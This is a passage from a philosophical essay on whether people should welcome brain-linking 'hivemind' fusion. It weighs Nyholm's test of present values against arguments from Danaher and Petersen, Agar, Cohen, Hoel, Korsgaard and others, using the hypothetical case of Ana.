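The lawyer does not need to already hold the new value. She can decide that less devotion to her work would be good for her while she is still as devoted as ever. So the test allows real changes of outlook. Ana should ask whether anything she now cares about gives her a reason to want to care less about privacy.

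### Why start from present values?

If Ana tried to defer to her future values instead, she would have to choose between possible futures. The fused mind would be glad that she had accepted, but an Ana who refused might be just as glad, thirty years later, that she had stayed separate. To decide which of them to trust, she needs a standard, and she can only use one that she has now.

Anyone considering "radical enhancement", or raising human abilities far beyond anything now possible, faces the same difficulty, because enhanced people would judge the result by values that the enhancement had helped to form. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, finds it plausible that people facing this choice can only act on their current desires and values. Danaher and Petersen likewise keep some present standards, since without any they could not argue for hiveminds.

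This shows that Ana has to start from the values she holds now, but not that those values are right or that she must keep them. She can correct them as she learns more. Blackford adds that people are already somewhat open to changes in their own desires and values, which is why they often cope with life-changing choices. He doubts that this openness is enough for a change as dramatic as radical enhancement, and sees some reason to approach it in small steps.

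If the openness is too general, the test becomes useless. Suppose one of Ana's present values is to value whatever is truly good. Then every good change has the support of a present value, but Ana still doesn't know which changes are good. The test is useful only when the supporting values are specific enough to count against some changes, as friendship, privacy and the relief of suffering are.

### What would a slaveholder have concluded?

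If people today may judge future values by their own, people in the past could claim the same right. A Virginia planter in 1780 who heard that his descendants would condemn slavery could ask whether his present values supported this change, decide that they did not, and dismiss abolition as an unwelcome future value. He would seem to be doing just what Nyholm recommends.

Whether the slaveholder would endorse abolition depends largely on which of his values he considers. Suppose he considers only his respect for property, the value that abolition most obviously threatens. Virginia's law treats the people he holds as his property, and abolition would take much of his wealth without his consent, so respect for property, as he understands it, does not support the change. But a value rarely gives someone a reason to care less about it. The lawyer's pride in her work, for example, gives her no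 reason to care less about work. If people considered only the threatened value, they would reject almost every change, including the one in Nyholm's own example.

Suppose instead that the planter considers all his values. In 1780 he probably thinks of himself as a Christian, an enemy of tyranny and a protector of families, and opponents of slavery appealed to all of these. On 1 March that year, Pennsylvania's legislature passed a law to abolish slavery gradually. In its preamble, the legislators recalled their abhorrence of the condition to which Britain had tried to reduce them, and concluded that they had a duty to extend some of their own freedom to others. They used a value they already held as a reason to change a practice they had accepted, which is the form of argument Nyholm asks for.

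Defenders of slavery could appeal to the same values, however.

| Value | Use by defenders of slavery | Use by abolitionists |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Owners may keep what they have lawfully bought | Each person owns his own body and labour |
| Liberty | Citizens may run their estates without interference | Nobody may hold another person in bondage |
| Christian duty | The Bible tells servants to obey their masters | People should treat others as they would wish to be treated |
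| Family | The head of a household governs its members | Slave sales separate parents from their children |

Some of this disagreement rested on false beliefs about enslaved people, and better information would have helped the abolitionists. The answer also depends on whose values count. If "the values we hold now" includes those of the people enslaved in Virginia in 1780, the case for abolition is overwhelming. Planters who count only their own values have already decided the most important question by leaving everyone else out.

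The wider version of the test is therefore much less conservative than the objection suggests. Abolition could pass it in 1780 without relying on the morality of a later century. Some slaveholders even recognized that slavery was wrong and kept slaves anyway. Patrick Henry wrote in 1773 that he could not justify owning slaves, but that living without them would be inconvenient.

Still, the test does not determine how much weight the planter should give each value. And in a society where every widely held value supported slavery, people could apply the test correctly and reject abolition, and the test would not reveal their mistake. So passing Nyholm's test gives people a reason to welcome a change but does not guarantee that the change is good, and a change that fails might still be good.

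Hindsight also makes the case look easier than it was. People today pick out the planter's values that they know led to the present. A society of fused minds could do the same with the values of our time. Its historians would find plenty of love songs about two hearts becoming one, and might pay less attention to our praise of solitude. Almost any future society could find some ancestors who seem to support it, so that support should count only if it is good enough to persuade people before the change.

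### How far can a view travel?

Danaher and Petersen hope to settle such questions by reaching reflective equilibrium, the fit between principles and judgements that the philosopher John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgements, the moral opinions she forms when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would explain them, and where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure. She may have to give up any of them, but some are much harder to give up than others. Rawls thought that people were rightly confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and he used such judgements to test principles.

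This method handles the planter's case better than Nyholm's test does on its own. The planter profits from slavery, so his opinion of it should carry little weight. His hatred of being ruled without his consent is a judgement about the same kind of wrong, made from the position of the person wronged, and he has good reason to extend it to slavery.

Rawls did not limit how far a person's view could move. Someone who only makes her existing opinions more consistent will end close to where she began, but her outlook may change radically if she also considers the other plausible moral views and the arguments for them. Danaher and Petersen's gradual path to fusion depends on such radical change being possible.

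The method does restrict how Ana's views may change. She may revise her opinion of privacy because an argument persuades her, or because she learns something from a trial month. If the implant simply weakened her wish to be alone, her judgements and principles might fit together well afterwards, but not through reflection. Two careful people can also start from similar opinions, revise them differently, and reach different equilibria. Ana might give up some of her attachment to privacy to preserve her ideal of closeness, while her sister does the reverse. Both could end with coherent views, so coherence alone does not show which of them is right.

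### Can intimacy be traded against individuality?

Ana and her sister have treated closeness and privacy as rivals. Nyholm questions this by drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that values form a unity. In Dworkin's view, people can understand what one value requires only by interpreting it together with the others, so an apparent conflict is a reason to reconsider both values. One of his examples is a colleague who asks for comments on a bad draft. The choice seems to be between cruel honesty and a kind lie, but on reflection, kindness may never have required lying.

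If Dworkin is right, people have to interpret intimacy and meaning in harmony with individuality. Perhaps Ana values closeness to her partner partly because he is a separate person who chose to share thoughts he could have kept to himself. Fusion would then remove something that made intimacy worth having, so it would not give her more intimacy. The values that seemed to support fusion would no longer support it, and it would fail Nyholm's test.

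Isaiah Berlin held the opposite view, which philosophers call value pluralism. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he argued that real goods can conflict, that no single scale measures them all, and that choosing between them can mean losing something of value. A government may be right to restrict liberty to reduce poverty, but it should admit that its citizens have lost some liberty and not pretend that they have gained a better kind. On this view, intimacy and individuality are separate goods. Ana could reasonably give up some individuality for greater intimacy, and fusion might pass the test.

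Pluralism permits this trade but does not recommend it. Because the values have no common scale, Ana makes no mistake if she keeps her privacy. Berlin also thought each person needs some area of freedom that nobody may invade, so a pluralist can refuse to give up individuality altogether. After most trades between values, a person can choose a different balance later. A parent who puts her children before her career can return to work when they are older, but after complete fusion there may be no separate Ana to change her mind.

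Danaher and Petersen give three replies to the worry that fusion would sacrifice individuality. The simplest is that every way of life sacrifices something. A devoted parent may have a less successful career, and nobody concludes that parenthood is undesirable. They therefore think it is enough if fusion serves some goods and compensates for its significant losses. This is a good answer if Berlin is right, but a follower of Dworkin would say it assumes the disputed claim that intimacy remains a gain after individuality has gone.

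Another reply interprets intimacy differently. People who want to be close to someone usually want to get behind that person's exterior, and Danaher and Petersen think this wish, followed all the way, leads to fusion. They see "nothing in the inner logic of intimacy" that rules it out. But something can be good up to a point without being best at its extreme. For example, someone who wants a shorter commute does not necessarily want to live in the office. Dworkin would also ask how intimacy fits with other values, which its inner logic alone cannot settle.

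The most ambitious reply is that fusion might preserve individuality on a larger scale. If an individual can span more than one human body, a fused mind could be a single large individual, with much of what people value in individualism. This reply tries to bring the values into harmony, as Dworkin requires. But the individuality it preserves would be the fused mind's, and Ana hoped to keep her own. It also makes intimacy harder to find, because a single individual has no partner within it and would have to look for intimacy with other minds, as Ana does now.

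### Do people have a reason to stay human?

Nyholm would let any present value give way if enough other present values supported the change. Some writers see a further reason to resist, either because human beings should keep to human values or because what already exists has a special claim to be preserved. In *Humanity's End*, Nicholas Agar (2010) argues that the value of an experience is relative to a species, so people have a strong reason to remain human. A bat may get a great deal out of catching moths in the dark, but that experience would not make Ana's life better. Similarly, the fused mind's gladness might be very good for that kind of being without giving Ana a reason to become one.

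Agar accepts some forms of enhancement. In a blog post, *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), Danaher remarked that Agar's earlier work had suggested this. As Blackford explains, Agar accepts improvements that bring people up to roughly the best that humans can now achieve, but rejects those that would take them far beyond Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed or Jeanne Calment's 122-year lifespan. He thinks that people who fully understood what radical enhancement involves would prefer to stay much as they are.

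According to *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Agar also distinguishes whether a person would continue to exist from what makes her continued existence valuable. This strengthens his case against complete fusion, because even if Ana survived in some sense, she might lose most of what she now lives for.

Human values can favour becoming something other than human. Blackford points out that people's standards may come from human nature and still favour changing it. For instance, people can be dissatisfied with violent aggression and want their descendants to have less of it. He cites Allen Buchanan's argument that people's standard of goodness seems partly independent of human nature, since they can judge human nature to be a mixture of good and bad. Curiosity, a very human value, can also support such a change. Blackford mentions Jonathan Glover's 1984 suggestion that human beings might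 one day reach the limits of what they can understand about the universe, and that their descendants might be grateful for a decision to raise those limits.

Agar's argument also doesn't fully apply to fusion, because fusion need not change anyone's species. A couple with linked brains might still be able to have children with other human beings. A defender of Agar could say that a shared way of life matters here, not biology. But the Virginian planter also had a way of life, and his attachment to it was no reason to preserve slavery. The defender would have to explain why the human way of life is worth keeping, and the case against fusion would then depend mostly on that explanation.

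### Does existing value have a special claim?

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) offers an argument that does not depend on species. In *Rescuing conservatism*, he defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) illustrates this bias with the Great Pyramid of Giza. Suppose builders could put up a finer pyramid, but only by destroying the old one and using its site. Many people would want the old one left alone because they value that particular pyramid, not just the amount of beauty it contains. Cohen calls this particular valuing and distinguishes it from personal valuing, as when a family keeps a shabby dining table because of the conversations they have had around it.

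Cohen applied both ideas to human beings. He wrote that he would not want genetic engineers to remove all of humanity's bad features, and guessed that this was partly because those features belong to the package that people cherish. He thought that human beings have a certain kind of value, and that people have an additional reason to preserve them: "that they are us".

This argument works fairly well in the planter's case. Cohen wanted to conserve things that have value, and slavery had no value worth conserving. Cohen's bias toward conservation is also not absolute, so the wrong done to the people the planter enslaved would easily outweigh the value of his elegant house. But we still need another standard to decide which existing things are valuable.

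Pugh and colleagues doubt that Cohen's view supports a general objection to enhancement, as they had already argued in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013). Some enhancements preserve existing value, as a life-extending drug does by preserving the person. Others may bring benefits large enough to outweigh the bias. They also suspect that the bias may just be status quo bias, the habit of preferring the present state simply because it is the present one. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) offers a possible defence by comparing three ways to justify the wish to preserve existing things of value and favouring the one he calls object-affecting. If the reason to preserve something lies in what replacement does to it, the wish need not be mere habit. Applied to people, this justification would count Ana's loss against fusion, but it would count no loss to a fused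 mind that never came to exist.

Pugh and colleagues also reply that enhancement usually improves human beings rather than replacing them. This reply works well for better memory or longer life, but less well for complete fusion, which resembles the case of the pyramids because the fused mind could exist only if two particular people ceased to exist separately. Cohen's argument is therefore stronger against complete fusion than against most enhancements. It has much less force against a link that left Ana and her partner as two people, and might support one if the link helped to preserve their relationship.

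Loyalty to a group also needs some justification beyond the thought "that they are us." A man may save his drowning brother before two strangers, but he may not choose whom to save by race. Pugh and colleagues conclude that even if people are permitted to favor humanity, this partiality can at most set limits on enhancement.

### Would an inhuman future be beyond judgement?

The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel takes a stricter view in his essay *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, which treats keeping humanity human as a basic moral principle that does not derive from happiness or survival. He argues that being human has moral worth in itself, which he thinks a visitor to Pompeii feels on seeing the casts of mothers sheltering their children. He also argues that the further a civilisation departs from human life, the less present ethics applies to it, until judging it makes no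 more sense than judging lions morally.

Hoel admits that "human" is a subjective term and proposes a "Shakespeare test" to make it slightly less so. A future passes if Shakespeare's plays still reflect how people live and people can still appreciate the plays. A future in which people have colonised the galaxy or abolished disease could pass, since they might still fall in love and betray their friends.

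Hoel thinks a group mind would fail. Surgeons once treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, and some of their patients then behaved as if they had two streams of consciousness. Hoel infers that reconnecting the halves of the brain would at some point turn two streams into one, and that connecting two people's brains closely enough would probably do the same. He notes that individual neurons have no consciousness of their own, and fears that people who became parts of a larger mind would lose theirs, so that the birth of a global mind might look like "the murder of billions".

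The comparison with neurons is weak evidence for this. If a neuron was never conscious, it has nothing to lose by belonging to a brain, so the comparison cannot show what would happen to a conscious person who joined a larger mind. Cochrane's analogy of a musical chord suggests another outcome, in which two people share some experiences but remain separate people.

Hoel's reasons are also in tension. If we cannot use present ethics to judge inhuman futures, we cannot use it to condemn them either. He can avoid this by separating the life of a group mind from the process that creates it. Perhaps nobody today can judge how well a planetary mind would live, but if creating it would end billions of separate lives, people today can judge that, because the lives are theirs. This is a serious objection to complete and universal fusion, but it has little bearing on a couple who share some sensations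 and could still enjoy *Romeo and Juliet*.

The Shakespeare test measures how familiar a future is, not how good it is. The planter of 1780 could have kept Shakespeare on his shelves. Hoel accepts much of this. He says the human future he prefers may include racism, religious wars and even another holocaust, but he still prefers it because he thinks human beings are the best the future can offer.

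A reader who commented below the essay argued that human beings destroy other species and treat a small inconvenience today as more real than a catastrophe tomorrow. The best hope of saving humanity, the reader wrote, might be to make people less human by editing out the tendency to discount the future so steeply. This would be a large change to human nature, but the argument for it offers the kind of support Nyholm asks for, because it appeals to the survival of humanity and of other species, which many people already value.

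## Do values people hold now speak for or against fusion?

By Nyholm's test, Ana has a reason to welcome fusion only if something she already cares about supports it. Danaher and Petersen think four widely shared values do: intimacy, problem solving, impartiality and a meaningful life. Whether they are right depends on which kind of fusion the clinic offers. Mild fusion would let Ana and her partner share some sensations, thoughts or plans while remaining two people who could disconnect. Complete fusion would leave one mind with two bodies.

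### Does intimacy need two people?

Most people think closeness to others is a central part of a good life. Aristotle's ideal friends treat each other as equals and give as much as they receive, and romantic love aims at something similar. But Danaher and Petersen argue that some barrier always remains between separate people. A high degree of phenomenal unity would remove the mental part of that barrier, so fusion promises a more perfect intimacy than anyone can now have.

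They support this with a passage from Ernest Becker, who wrote in 1971 that people keep bumping against each other's exteriors, even in sex, and that their insides melt together only at the moment of orgasm. He complained that even then "a melting is not a communication", because it overcomes separateness without revealing anyone's inner life. Revelation needs one person to reveal something and another to learn it. So the passage supports a link that would show Ana what her partner feels, but not one that would leave no separate person to learn it.

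Two years before the hivemind paper, Danaher noticed a similar problem in a post on his blog, *Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (2018). He observed that if only one thinker or experiencer is left, "there is no sharing".

Some philosophers think that lovers already form a kind of union. *Love, Plural Subjects & Normative Constraint* quotes Robert Nozick, who wrote that lovers feel they have become a new entity, a "we". *Personal Love and Intimacy* describes theories in which lovers pool their well-being and even their autonomy, until they no longer have distinct interests. Alan Soble objects that love involves caring about someone for that person's own sake, which requires the two to have distinct interests. Suppose Ana's partner turns down a job abroad so that she can stay near her dying father. If the couple have only one set of interests, he has made a sensible decision but has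 given up nothing for her.

Kisolo-Ssonko suggests a more flexible view, in which two people's wills become more entangled as each identifies more with the couple. Partners can then be very closely united while each can still give way to the other or refuse to. A mild link might bring Ana and her partner closer to this kind of union than talking can.

A hermit who has stopped missing people is not lonely, but nobody would call him intimate with anyone. This weakens one argument a defender of complete fusion could make, that people want intimacy mainly to stop being lonely and that a fused mind would not miss its partner.

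Even mild sharing doesn't always bring people closer. When Ana has a headache, she may want her partner to bring her an aspirin, not to feel the headache too. Danaher and Petersen also say that people could pursue this ideal in groups of different sizes, but a confidence is intimate partly because Ana doesn't share it with everybody. The argument from intimacy therefore best supports a partial link among very few people.

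### Do people need fused minds to solve problems?

The argument from problem solving starts from the claim that a good life includes achieving things, which individuals are not very good at doing alone. Danaher and Petersen say that an untrained human left in the wild would die sooner than a chimpanzee, and that people survive only because they inherit tools and techniques. They add that the same research effort now produces less, and that large international teams make the breakthroughs a lone genius might once have made. A modern scientific paper may have no single author who understands all of it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "distributed comprehension". Danaher and Petersen conclude that staying prosperous will take more rational unity, perhaps enough to count as a "hivemind".

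This is good evidence that cooperation matters, but the people who cooperated had separate minds and passed on their techniques by teaching and imitation. Distributed comprehension counts against the need for a fused mind, since a team can finish a paper that no single mind could grasp. Smaller returns from research may also have causes that a brain link would not remove. If scientists made the easier discoveries first, a fused team would still face the harder ones.

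People can also act as one while remaining separate. In Sebo's example from *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, two people take a walk, each intending to walk if the other does. Because these intentions fit together, the pair are two separate agents and one shared agent at the same time. Danaher and Petersen's examples of growing rational unity are equally ordinary. Parents text each other about who can collect a sick child, and companies divide huge tasks with project-management software. A brain link might do some of this faster, but people would have a reason to get the surgery only if the link were also better than the next version of the software.

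There is also a cost to making a group think alike. Suppose three doctors each diagnose a disease correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote is right almost 90 per cent of the time. If a link made all three doctors adopt the first doctor's opinion, they would be right only 80 per cent of the time. A well-designed fused mind could pool the doctors' evidence instead of copying one opinion, and might do better than the vote. But it would still have to catch its own mistakes, so, like a team, it would need parts that could examine a patient separately and disagree.

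Danaher and Petersen consider the objection that solving a problem has little value unless individual people solve it. They reply that finding a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it. They are right, but if only the cure matters, ordinary teams with better instruments will do as well as a fused mind, provided they find it. If, as some philosophers hold, achieving something difficult is good in itself, then it does matter who achieves it, and Ana could not be one of the achievers after complete fusion. Danaher and Petersen concede that readers may have a "nagging suspicion" that individualism is built into this way of thinking about achievement. Their argument gives people a reason to want more rational unity for particular tasks, but hardly any reason to want phenomenal unity, which may be of little use in running a laboratory.

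### Is one person the same as impartiality between two?

Moral outlooks often praise people who can set their own interests aside. Danaher and Petersen argue that individualism makes this harder, because people who think of themselves as separate, lasting selves tend to favour and overrate themselves. They cite Derek Parfit, who felt less imprisoned in himself after he came to believe that the boundaries between persons are shallower than they seem. They also cite Buddhists of the Abhidharma tradition, who blame attachment to the self for vices such as greed, pride and jealousy. A fused mind would have no separate selves to favour, which Danaher and Petersen describe as "a perfected form of impartial altruism".

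They accept that individualism also encourages responsibility, courage and charity, and that someone who keeps the illusion of a separate self can live a good life. They conclude only that there are other moral ways to live.

However, impartiality is a way of treating different people. A judge is impartial between two neighbours if she gives the same weight to each one's claims. If the neighbours fused, their lawsuit would end, but nobody would have judged it fairly. Altruism also requires different people, since it means taking on a burden for someone else's benefit. A fused mind that tired one of its bodies to rest the other would be acting for its own benefit, as Ana does when she carries her shopping in her left hand to rest her right.

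Many philosophers think this difference is morally important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that seeking the greatest total good across lives, unlike within a single life, affects many people and so can ignore their separateness. For example, Ana may accept a painful operation now to be healthier in old age. If a surgeon operated on her sister to give Ana the same benefit, the total pain and benefit might be the same, but her sister would have a complaint.

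A link might hide such complaints without removing them. In Sebo's *The Just Soul* (2014), two people gradually become a day self and a night self in the same person. Sebo argues that they still count as separate units of moral concern when the process is complete. On his view, this holds for any parties in "the circumstances of justice", which means roughly that their claims can conflict and they need fair terms for living together, whether or not their bodies, psychology or life stories are continuous. If the night self drinks and the day self wakes up with the hangover, the day self has been wronged. A fused mind with such divisions would still have to learn to be impartial between its parts.

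A defender could answer that if people behave better, it hardly matters whether we call it altruism. Someone who felt a stranger's hunger as her own, for example, would feed him. This is a fair case for a mild link. If Ana could feel her partner's migraine, she might turn the music down. But the link would give her no new reason to help people outside it, and she might neglect them more because she had two bodies to look after. Parfit changed his outlook by thinking about personal identity, and Buddhists have meditated for centuries to loosen attachment to the self. If that attachment is the problem, these methods treat it more directly than linking brains would, and the concern they encourage can extend to strangers.

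### Would a fused life mean more?

The argument from meaning has a modest part and an ambitious one. The modest part is a reply to the worry that a life without a separate self would be pointless. Subjectivists think a life has meaning if it contains the right experiences, such as satisfaction. Objectivists think it must achieve something good, such as discovering a truth or creating something beautiful, and hybrid theories require some of both. A fused mind could in principle meet all of these conditions.

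Danaher and Petersen take the reasoning from Baptiste Le Bihan, who defends the Buddhist denial of the self against the charge of nihilism. In Danaher's summary of that work, *Does Life Have Meaning if the Self Does not Exist?* (2018), the only theories that clearly conflict with the denial are those that base life's meaning on a soul. This is a good defence of a fused mind that already exists, but it gives Ana no reason to join one, because she can meet the same conditions for meaning as she is.

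The ambitious part depends on Nozick's idea of organic unity. Something has organic unity when diverse parts work together as a whole, as specialised cells do in a human body. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick argued that this property explains much of what people value. They admire paintings that unify varied colours and themes, prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's because it explains more kinds of fact, and rank human beings above worms. Organic unity comes in degrees, and the more diverse the parts are, the harder they are to unify.

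Danaher, in *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021), reconstructs Nozick's case as an inference to the best explanation. People rank things in certain ways, and organic unity would best explain those rankings, so organic unity is probably what they value. Danaher finds the idea intriguing but the evidence thin, since Nozick did not systematically survey how people rank things. Danaher also strongly rejects using the theory to compare the worth of human lives.

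For Nozick, a thing's value depends on how well it is integrated within its own boundaries, whereas a life gains meaning by connecting with what lies beyond its boundaries. A person can connect with something that stays outside her, as a scientist does with the problem she works on, or become part of a larger whole. Danaher and Petersen report that Nozick thought the second way especially good for meaning, and they present fusion as a very thorough version of it.

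But Nozick's theory does not clearly favour complete fusion. A hundred musicians all playing the same note are more unified than an orchestra, but their concert would be worse. If fusion blended two people's memories and characters until nothing distinguished them, the result might have more unity but less diversity than the couple had, and the theory gives no way to calculate whether organic unity had increased. A mild link that let two different people work together more closely is a safer example of what Nozick admired.

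Complete fusion would also move the boundary of the self outwards. If meaning comes from connecting with something beyond oneself, Ana might gain some by joining her partner. But her partner would then be part of the fused mind, which would have to find meaning by connecting with something else. A fused mind that included everyone would have very little outside itself to connect with.

Danaher and Petersen add that many people feel death makes life less meaningful, and that a member of a collective might take part in a life that lasts for centuries, as companies outlive their founders. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a company's survival doesn't keep its founders alive. Whether Ana would survive in the collective or only leave something behind in it is a question about personal identity.

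Nyholm answers the argument from meaning by saying that a meaningful life is partly self-directed. He cites Ahlin Marceta, who argues in *An Individualist Theory of Meaning* (2021) that people can find purpose by continually trying to become someone whom a better version of themselves would endorse. Ahlin Marceta borrows the theory's structure from philosophers of autonomy. For instance, an alcoholic may crave a drink but have a deeper and more stable wish for a long, healthy life. She governs herself when she acts on the wish she endorses after careful reflection. Bringing her cravings into line with that wish takes discipline and may take her whole life, and Ahlin Marceta thinks the effort itself gives her a direction.

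Mild fusion could help with such a project. If Ana were the alcoholic, a partner who felt the craving begin could ring her before she reached the shop. After complete fusion, the fused mind might direct itself very well, but Ana would no longer be directing anything. Ahlin Marceta's theory alone does not settle whether that matters, because it shows that individuals can find meaning through self-direction, not that this is the only way. But Nyholm says that self-direction is part of a meaningful life, which is enough to make its disappearance a loss that the larger whole would have to make up for.

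### Can people simply stop being individuals?

All four arguments assume that people could give up individuality if they had good enough reasons. Christine Korsgaard gives a reason to doubt this in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a reply to Parfit. She grants, for the sake of argument, his claim that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, but argues that people must still regard themselves as unified because they have to act.

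Suppose the two halves of your brain disagree about what to do, and each sends its own orders to your limbs. The two sides of your body will try to do different things, and neither half will succeed. Because they share one body, they have to agree. Deliberation requires unity too. When you choose between two desires, you think of yourself as something over and above them that chooses for a reason, rather than just waiting to see which is stronger.

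Korsgaard extends this to unity over time: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She argues that friendships and careers last for years, so even if a series of short-lived agents occupied one body, each would need the others' cooperation to have any kind of life.

She accepts that there are agents of other sizes. People who live on the same territory badly need to form a state, with agreed ways of settling conflicts and planning for the future. But the mental functions that occupy one body need unity even more urgently, so as things stand, the human body is the basic kind of agent.

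Christie, who imagined the Borg-like society discussed earlier, bases a similar conclusion on biology. Each human has her own history to draw on, is a physically separate organism, and can usually plan for her own future. Christie thinks a moral theory for humans has to respect this natural separateness, even if Parfit is right that it is metaphysically shallow. To show how much depends on this separateness, he describes two species that lack it.

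The "mergers" are like humans, except that when two unattached mergers come close together, they shake hands uncontrollably and their hands fuse for several years. If someone tickles the shared hand, both laugh, and if someone cuts it, both feel pain. Each keeps his or her own desires and plans. In a 2018 post, Danaher points out that an attached merger could not promise to visit a friend unless the other half agreed to come along, and that a court could not imprison a thief without also imprisoning whoever was attached to him. He adds that people have dealt with similar problems in the lives of conjoined twins, so the mergers' morality would be unusual but not unrecognisable.

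In Christie's other species, the "collective", all the bodies share one mind. If one member remembers something, they all do, and if one wins the lottery, they are all elated. Danaher compares the bodies to cells, which matter only as parts of the whole agent. Praising or blaming one body for an action would make no more sense than praising a hand, and this is the morality Christie found so hard to imagine.

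Danaher and Petersen point out that some people do not seem tied to individualism at all. The philosopher Galen Strawson, for example, describes himself as a succession of brief selves with little sense of a continuing story. His example counts against the claim that everyone must feel like a lasting individual, but it does not answer Korsgaard's point, which is about action. Even if Strawson has been many selves, they have shared one body and have had to agree on what it does.

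Danaher and Petersen's better reply is that Korsgaard's and Christie's arguments depend on present technology. Korsgaard says so herself. She discusses Thomas Nagel's imaginary "series-person", whom a machine copies into new matter every year after the age of thirty, and she would count the series as one person because it could carry out unified plans. She adds that mere technological possibilities leave the present need for unity "untouched". That is a good answer to someone who says that people need not be unified agents now, but it does not answer Danaher and Petersen, who are asking about a time when the technology exists.

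Korsgaard argues that two people who communicate well enough can become a single agent for a particular activity, even if no single subject has both people's experiences. She also thinks that the unity of one person's consciousness consists in the ability to coordinate conscious activities. If that is right, a link good enough to coordinate two people's seeing, remembering and planning might provide much of what phenomenal unity requires.

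Even with their brains connected, Ana and her partner would still have two bodies, often in different places. If a car pulled out in front of Ana's bicycle while her partner was frying onions, one body would have to brake at once while the other watched the pan. A fast enough fused mind might manage both, as a pianist manages two hands, so the practical need that Korsgaard describes would weaken as the link became faster and more reliable. But whenever the link failed, each body would again urgently need an agent of its own, and after years of complete fusion there might not be one. This is a reason to prefer a mild link, which leaves two people who can each take over.

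Christie's argument has a different weakness. The strangeness of the collective's morality suggests that separateness matters a great deal to the morality people have now, but it does not show that losing separateness would be bad. Beings who could not die would also have a very different morality, with no rules about murder or inheritance, but that doesn't make death good. Christie's examples do show that some of the changes would begin before minds fuse. The mergers share only a hand, and they already need new rules about promises and punishment.

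### What could go wrong?

Even a mild link between minds could reduce people's privacy. Encryption, like that on Danaher and Petersen's imagined skull button, would keep strangers out, but it would not protect people from those they let in. If Ana is linked to her partner and a friend tells her in confidence that he is ill, her partner may know before she has decided what to do, even though the friend never agreed to any link. Engineers could reduce this problem by letting Ana block particular thoughts, but the more she blocked, the less of the promised intimacy she would get.

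Fused groups might also refuse or expel people. An office can employ someone with chronic pain without much discomfort to her colleagues. In a group with high phenomenal unity, everyone would feel her pain, so the members would have a strong motive to keep her out. Someone with severe depression or an unpopular opinion might be equally unwelcome. Expulsion could be worse than refusal, because a person who had relied on the group's memories for years might lose much of what she knew. Danaher and Petersen come closest to a reply when they say that members who keep enough individuality should be free to leave, but that freedom wouldn't protect members whom the others want to expel.

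Several fused groups might become rivals. Members of each could feel great sympathy for one another but know very little about how life feels to outsiders, and they might be unable to doubt what everyone in their group believed. Korsgaard's comparison with states is worrying because states are groups that have learned to act as one, and they fight wars. Danaher and Petersen hope that people would come to see everyone as part of a single hivemind, which would leave no rivals. But they also insist that nobody should have to join, and there will be outsiders as long as some people refuse or join different groups.

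Critics may say that history has already tested the idea. Communist regimes put the community above the individual, and some nationalist and imperial regimes did much the same. Millions of people died, officials mismanaged economies, and innovation slowed. Danaher and Petersen agree that people should learn from this, and they blame much of the suffering on coercion, but they think the comparison is weak. Communists wanted to end capitalism and make people freer and more equal, which Danaher and Petersen consider a partly individualist aim. Nationalists wanted an ethnically pure state. Neither group was trying to create a single mind, and both excused their victims' suffering as necessary for utopia. Danaher and Petersen present fusion as one good possibility among many, not as a utopia that could justify such suffering.

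They are right about the aims, but whatever the rulers ultimately wanted, the danger arose when powerful people treated the whole as more important than its members while the members could still suffer. A society halfway to fusion would be in the same position, because some people would already speak for the collective while others still had separate lives to lose.

Danaher and Petersen also suggest that past attempts may have failed because people could not escape the practical and biological need for individuality, and that technology might remove this obstacle. This is plausible for some failures. For example, a planner who could feel the hunger in a distant village would find it harder to believe a false report of a good harvest. But individuality also protected people. A dictator could punish citizens for what they said, but he could not easily find out what they thought. A link between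 minds would give later dictators a way to find out.

Most of the support that present values give to mild fusion does not extend to complete fusion:

| Value | Mild fusion | Complete fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | Each partner can learn more of what the other feels | No partner remains to be close to |
| Problem solving | A link might speed up joint work, though teams and tools already do much of it | Good results do not require a single mind, and independent checks may disappear |
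| Impartiality | Shared pain gives people a motive to help, but only those they are linked to | Nobody is left inside to be impartial between, and outsiders may fare no better |
| Meaning | Ana joins something larger and still directs her own life | The whole may be less diverse, and Ana no longer directs anything |

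## Could something be valuable for us though we do not value it yet?

Nyholm's test judges fusion by values that people hold now, while deferring to the fused mind would mean judging it by values that only fusion creates. On a view between these two, something is good for a person if she would want it once she came to know it fully and thought it over carefully. This idealised preference may differ from anything she wants today, but it depends on what she is like today.

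People already reason this way about small things. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who has no desire to try pineapple but would love the taste, so eating some would be good for him. Sobel also describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. Getting her wish would not be good for her. Similarly, fusion could be good for Ana even though she has no desire to try it, but it could also be bad for someone who longs for it.

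### Lewis's theory and Bostrom's use of it

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) starts from the rough idea that "values are what we are disposed to value". A disposition is a tendency that something has even when nothing triggers it. A glass, for example, is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf. Similarly, a person may be disposed to value something she has never come across. On Lewis's more careful definition, our values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions for judging them.

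Lewis takes valuing something to be wanting to want it. If Ana wants to look at her phone during dinner but wishes she didn't, she does not value looking at it. Under his ideal conditions, a person imagines the thing as fully as possible. Sobel points out that Lewis requires a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. Ana would need to imagine vividly how it feels when her partner's mood enters her own mind, but she would not need to know who made the implant.

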